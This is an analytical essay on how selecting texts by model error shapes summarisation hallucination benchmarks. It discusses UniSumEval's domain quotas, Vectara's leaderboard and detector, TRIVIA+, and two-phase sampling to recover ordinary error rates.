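Selecting texts by error changes the mix of text types in a benchmark as well as its difficulty. Suppose a company's staff summarise four emails for every contract, and a builder collects 800 emails and 200 contracts as candidates. If 4% of the emails and 40% of the contracts lead at least one pool model to make an error, the benchmark will contain 32 emails and 80 contracts. Contracts will then make up 71% of the benchmark, compared with 20% of the texts the staff summarise.

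The share of the selected set that belongs to any one kind of text is

w × s / S

where w is its share of the candidates, s its own selection rate and S the selection rate over all candidates. For contracts that is 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.112, or 71%.

Some kinds of text qualify more often because their summaries are longer. In UniSumEval, summaries average 43 words for everyday conversations and 165 for medical papers, or roughly two and seven sentences. Suppose a judge flags each sentence independently with a 1% probability, and a text qualifies if at least one sentence across its nine summaries is flagged. Then 17% of the conversations and 47% of the papers would qualify. A benchmark builder who wants to avoid this effect could rank texts by the share of their summary sentences that the judge flags.

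### Equal quotas

The usual remedy is a quota, meaning a fixed number of texts of each kind. UniSumEval takes 25 texts per dataset, which guarantees that nine domains appear, but nobody's work is divided equally among domains such as science fiction and hotel bookings. An average over equal quotas therefore doesn't reflect any particular user's work, which matters when models do badly in different domains. These are some of the faithfulness scores that Lee and colleagues report by domain.

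| Summariser | How-to articles | Government reports | Meetings | All nine domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 96.0% | 85.3% | 61.4% | 80.7% |
| Phi-2 | 62.8% | 100.0% | 81.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 97.2% | 98.8% | 92.1% | 96.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 93.3% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 97.6% |

Flan-T5 and Phi-2 score almost the same on average, but Flan-T5 is 33 points better for someone who summarises how-to articles and 20 points worse for someone who summarises meetings. The order of GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1 also reverses between those two domains, though with 25 texts in each, that could be chance.

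The weights are easy to overlook even within one paper. UniSumEval's main results average over four groups of texts (short prose, long prose, short dialogue and long dialogue) rather than over its nine domains. Long prose contains three domains and each of the other groups two, so a government report counts for less than a booking conversation. The choice of average hardly matters here, since BART gets 84.1% by groups and 84.7% by domains, but it could change the order of the models in a benchmark with more uneven groups.

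Lee and colleagues also publish a "domain stability" score, which is 100 minus the gap between a model's best and worst domains. For faithfulness, Flan-T5 gets 65.4 and GPT-4-turbo 92.1. When the gap is as large as Flan-T5's, the average may mislead. A small gap may just be noise, because nine noisy scores will differ even if a model is equally good in every domain. If a model hallucinates in 5 of 25 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 9% to 39%. A builder who wants to report results by domain would do better with three domains of 75 texts than nine of 25.

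### Which errors end up in the set

Quotas also affect which types of error a benchmark can show. Lee and colleagues broke down the errors in summaries of their selected texts and found that the small non-LLM summarisers had the highest rate of contradictions in all four groups of texts. The proprietary models' few relation errors came mainly from long dialogue, where a summariser has to keep track of who said or did what to whom. Without its 50 interviews and meetings, UniSumEval would have suggested that strong models no longer make relation errors.

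The effect of selection on the mix of error types is harder to determine. In UniSumEval, one flagged error was enough to admit a text, so the rule by itself can't have changed the proportions among flagged errors, although the quotas applied afterwards could have. A rule that requires two or more models to err can change them, because it discards errors that only one model makes. If models tend to confuse the same two names but invent different background facts, such a rule will favour confused names.

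The errors that the judge missed are a bigger worry. Suppose 100 texts lead to a wrong name and another 100 to a wrong relation, and the judge catches 90 of the first kind and 30 of the second. Three quarters of the selected texts would then involve wrong names, even though both errors are equally common. Something like this may well have happened in UniSumEval, whose judge missed more of the strong models' errors. Since nobody labelled summaries of the rejected texts by hand, we don't know which types of error those summaries contain. The judge assigned an error type to every sentence it flagged in all 16,200 summaries. Publishing those labels would show how the quotas changed the mix of error types, but not which errors the judge missed.

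### Choosing difficult texts by their properties

A builder can avoid the pool by choosing texts with features that ought to make them hard, as *HalluHard* did for its questions. The largest example for summaries is Vectara's leaderboard, relaunched in November 2025. The best models had scored close together on the original 1,000 articles, so the company replaced those articles with 7,731 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 English words). The new articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport.

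Vectara classed 3,792 of the articles as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a news feature about coping with panic attacks, and its high-complexity example is a passage from a technical manual about which pins on a device determine how it boots. The announcement gives no rule for separating the two classes.

The main advantage over selection by error is that Vectara did not choose articles because a particular model had failed on them, so models released later are tested on the same terms as those available at launch. The set is also large enough to separate models with similar hallucination rates. By the earlier calculation, telling a 2% rate from a 3% one takes about 3,800 summaries per model, so 7,731 would be enough even if the new articles were no harder than the old. But scoring that many is practical only because Vectara uses a detector, HHEM. At UniSumEval's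 price of $15 per summary, human labels would cost about $116,000 for each model.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, and Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 had slightly higher rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, was at 13.6% and missed the top 25. Newer models have appeared since, so these results are no longer a guide to choosing a summariser.

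With so many articles, the sampling error is small, about 0.4 points either way for Flash-Lite and 0.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, so scoring similar articles with HHEM would almost certainly show the gap between them again. The cause of the gap is less clear, and Vectara does not explain why several models known for reasoning did badly. Under the new prompt, models must not infer anything, so a model that connects two facts in the article may lose marks even when the connection is correct.

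#### Longer articles, longer summaries

Vectara divided the articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rise with article length. Rates are also consistently higher for the complex articles. Vectara expected this, but part of the trend with length may come from how it counts hallucinations. A summary with one bad sentence counts as hallucinated, and the prompt allows a summary to be up to 20% as long as the article, so summaries of long articles can contain more sentences that might be wrong.

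UniSumEval's figures suggest that this could matter a good deal. Its government reports are about 40 times as long as its everyday conversations. Averaged over the nine summarisers, 96.5% of the sentences in summaries of the reports were faithful, the highest share of any domain, compared with 89.5% for the conversations, the lowest. If errors are independent and sentences average about 25 words, these shares correspond to hallucinations in about 20% of the summaries of reports and 18% of the summaries of conversations. The conversations therefore look much harder than the reports when errors are counted by sentence, but slightly easier when they are counted by summary.

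It seems doubtful that dialogue format affects faithfulness more than domain, although Lee and colleagues conclude that it does. Average faithfulness was 92.8% for the five prose domains and 90.7% for the four dialogue domains, a difference of about two points, while the prose domains ranged from 89.9% (science fiction) to 96.5%. Neither length nor format reliably predicts which texts models will summarize less faithfully, so builders should test such features on a small labelled sample before relying on them.

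#### Refusals and the detector

Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise and publishes an answer rate beside the hallucination rate. This is reasonable because a refusal misleads nobody, but it means that models are scored on different sets of articles. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 7.5% of all the articles, and on half of the hardest 5%. If it declines exactly that hardest 5%, its hallucination rate falls to about 5.3%, and its answer rate is still 95%, which is high enough for the top-25 chart.

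Vectara also sells HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations, and it recommends both at the end of the announcement. That is no reason to think it favours one summariser over another. But the announcement doesn't give HHEM's error rate on the new articles, and outsiders can't check it because the articles are private. Keeping them private does stop developers from training on them. If HHEM wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, a model that never hallucinated would score 3.0%, close to the leader's 3.3%.

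The company's own researchers developed FaithJudge because of the limits of such detectors, according to their paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which also describes a leaderboard built around FaithJudge. The relaunched leaderboard still uses HHEM, perhaps because FaithJudge would need human-labelled summaries of all 7,731 articles.

### TRIVIA+ and a list of desirable properties

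Long texts are also a problem for detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested six detection methods on TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers to questions about documents rather than summaries. The documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. All six methods did worse on documents of more than 5,000 characters than on those of under 1,000. A plain judge model declined least, with its F1 falling from 0.71 to 0.62, while the F1 of a detector trained on labelled examples fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Some of the fall could be due to differences in how common hallucinations are, which also affects F1. Still, adding long texts to make a benchmark harder may also make its automatic scores less reliable.

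People also find long texts difficult. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and 89% of the time when two agreed, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels for each answer.

They also set out seven properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have:

- hallucinations that models produced naturally, without anyone inserting or requesting them
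- test labels that people have verified
- long documents
- a separate set of training labels with realistic mistakes in them
- both contradictions and unsupported additions
- answers from several models
- texts from several domains

None of the 23 existing benchmarks they reviewed has all seven. FaithBench, for example, lacks the long documents and the imperfect training labels.

The first property is relevant to quotas. If a builder finds too few relation errors, it is better to look through more candidates than to have a model write some. Errors written on request are easy to spot, as the results for *HAD* suggested. A detector trained on HaluEval, where a model wrote the hallucinations on request, reached an F1 of 0.996, while the same kind of training gave only 0.66 on TRIVIA+ and 0.67 on another set of natural hallucinations.

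None of the properties on the list covers how the builders chose the texts, which is surprising because TRIVIA+ has its own filter. Chen and colleagues first put the questions to a large commercial model, which they cannot name for legal reasons. They kept a question only if the model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, as measured by ROUGE, a standard overlap score. Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B then answered the remaining questions.

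This is cheaper than UniSumEval's method because it needs no judge, but it is crude. A correct answer in a long sentence also shares few words with a one-word reference. In the finished benchmark, 35% of the answers contain hallucinations. The paper doesn't report the rate before filtering or the number of questions removed, so it is hard to tell how much the filter achieved. (A comparable earlier set, RAGTruth, has 29% with different models.)

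Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may leave out subtle hallucinations that repeat most of the right answer but change a detail. They compared how well detectors did at different levels of overlap and found little difference. That is reassuring about the answers they kept, but it gives no information about the questions they discarded.

### Estimating the ordinary rate from a hard set

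A builder who wants to know about the discarded texts has to label some of them. The three-model example from earlier, with 105 of 1,000 candidates kept, shows how few it takes. Model C, which had no part in the selection, erred on 22 of the 105, or 21%. Suppose the builder now draws 200 of the 895 rejected texts at random, has C summarise them, and has people label the summaries. They find four with hallucinations, or 2%. C's estimated rate on all the candidates is then

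s × r + (1 − s) × m = 0.105 × 0.21 + 0.895 × 0.02 = 0.040

where s is the selection rate, r the model's rate on the selected texts and m its rate on the audited rejects. The estimate is 4%, which matches the 40 errors that C makes on the 1,000 texts. Nearly half of it comes from the rejects. Without the audit, the builder could say only that C's rate is at least 2.2%.

Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. They take a cheap measurement of everyone in a large sample, then use the results to help choose a smaller group for an expensive measurement. Here the automatic judge provides the cheap measurement and the human annotators provide the expensive one.

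#### How precise the estimate is

People have labelled all 105 selected texts, so for these 1,000 candidates the only sampling error comes from the rejects. The standard error is

(1 − s) × √[ m(1 − m)/n × (1 − n/R) ]

where n is the number of audited rejects and R the number of rejects in all. With n = 200 and R = 895 it is about 0.8 percentage points. The last bracket is there because the audit covers a fair part of the rejects, which leaves less to guess.

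Four errors are too few for the usual rule of two standard errors either way. An exact calculation shows that four errors in 200 audited rejects are compatible with about 6 to 42 errors among all 895. Adding the 22 known errors gives a range of 2.8% to 6.4% for C's rate. If the builder wants to estimate the rate for the larger body of texts from which the 1,000 candidates came, the standard error rises to about 1.0 point, because the candidates are a sample of that body. Narrowing the margin to about one point for the 1,000 candidates would require auditing about 360 rejects in total.

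This saves little labelling. The builder has labelled 305 of C's summaries, and an equally precise estimate would have taken about 385 summaries of randomly chosen texts. Someone who wants only the ordinary rate might as well label a random sample. The audit makes sense for a builder who needs the hard set anyway, to compare models or test detectors.

It becomes more efficient as the filter improves. If C had the same overall rate but erred on only 0.2% of the rejects, the same 305 labels would give about as much precision as 860 random ones. How the labels are split between the two groups matters less. For a fixed number of labels, the best split is proportional to each group's share of the candidates times the standard deviation of its results. Here that means about 78 selected texts and 227 rejects, not far from the 105 and 200 in the example.

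Each model needs its own audit, because rejected texts that are easy for one model may be hard for another. The pool models need one too, because the judge will have missed some of their errors on the rejected texts. In UniSumEval, a few hundred human labels could have narrowed the earlier estimate that 2.1% to 3.1% of GPT-4-turbo's sentences were faulty.

As in the other checks, the labels should come from people who can't see the judge's verdicts. In TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues tested a judge model with a few examples in its prompt. Its F1 was 0.93 against labels from a similar judge without examples, but only 0.69 against human labels. An audit by a similar model would therefore make the rejects seem to contain fewer hallucinations than they do.

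#### Unequal chances instead of a cut-off

The same estimate can be written as a weighted count. Every selected text had a 100% chance of being labelled, so each error there counts once. Every reject had a 200 in 895 chance, so each error found there counts 895/200, or 4.475, times. The total is 22 + 4 × 4.475, or 39.9 in 1,000.

This version allows for more than two groups. A builder could label every text on which three models erred, half of those on which one did and a fifth of the rest, then divide each error by that text's chance of being labelled. This gives the builder many hard texts for comparing models and still lets them estimate the ordinary error rate. Machine-learning researchers use a similar idea in active testing, where a program chooses which test items to label next and uses weights to correct for its choices.

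Every text must have some chance of being labelled. A text that had no chance, like the 601 that UniSumEval rejected, has no weight, and no other text in the sample can represent it. Very small chances are also risky. If a text had a 1% chance of being labelled and the model erred on it, that one error counts as 100 errors.

#### From the candidates to real use

The estimate describes the candidate texts, which may not resemble what people summarise. Even a perfect estimate for UniSumEval's candidates would be an average over nine equally weighted domains. The solution is to make a separate estimate for each kind of text and weight it by how common that kind is in practice.

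Suppose the builder does this for the emails and contracts, with the invented results below.

| | Emails | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the staff's work | 80% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 4% | 40% |
| Model's rate on selected texts | 25% | 35% |
| Model's rate on audited rejects | 1% | 5% |
| Estimated rate on all texts of this kind | 2% | 17% |

In ordinary use, the model hallucinates in about 5% of its summaries. On the selected set, the rate would be 32% without quotas and 30% with equal quotas. The legal department, which handles only contracts, should expect 17%. Neither the 5% nor the 17% could be worked out from a single score on the hard set, but anyone with the figures in the table can calculate the rate for their own mix of texts.

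### What to publish with the scores

The most useful addition to a hard set is each model's score on a random sample of the same candidate texts. If a model's true hallucination rate is 4%, a random sample of 300 texts will produce about 12 errors, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%. That interval is too wide to rank good models, which is the hard set's purpose, but it is narrow enough to show readers that a 21% rate on the hard set is not the rate in ordinary use. At a selection rate of 10.5%, about 31 of the 300 texts will already be in the hard set and need no extra labelling.

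Existing benchmarks publish only part of what a reader needs. UniSumEval's paper gives its selection rule and names its nine models, but it reports the number of qualifying texts only in an appendix passage about the judge's reliability. The benchmark also has no random set. TRIVIA+ gives its overlap threshold but doesn't name the filtering model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* does make clear that the open-weight models used to filter its parametric questions are different from the proprietary models it ranks.

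A full statement would fit in a short table. This one uses the three-model example, with invented results for a random set of 300.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 texts, with their sources and the number of each kind |
| Selection rule | At least one of three models errs, with one summary per model |
| Pool | A, B and D, with versions, prompt and temperature |
| Selection rate, overall and for each kind of text | 10.5% overall, after people removed false flags |
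| Was each scored model in the pool? | A, B and D yes, C no |
| Summaries used for scoring | For A, B and D, the same ones that selected the texts |
| Hallucination rate on the hard set | A 61.9%, B 38.1%, D 38.1%, C 21.0% |
| Hallucination rate on the random set | A 6.7%, B 4.0%, D 4.0%, C 4.0% |
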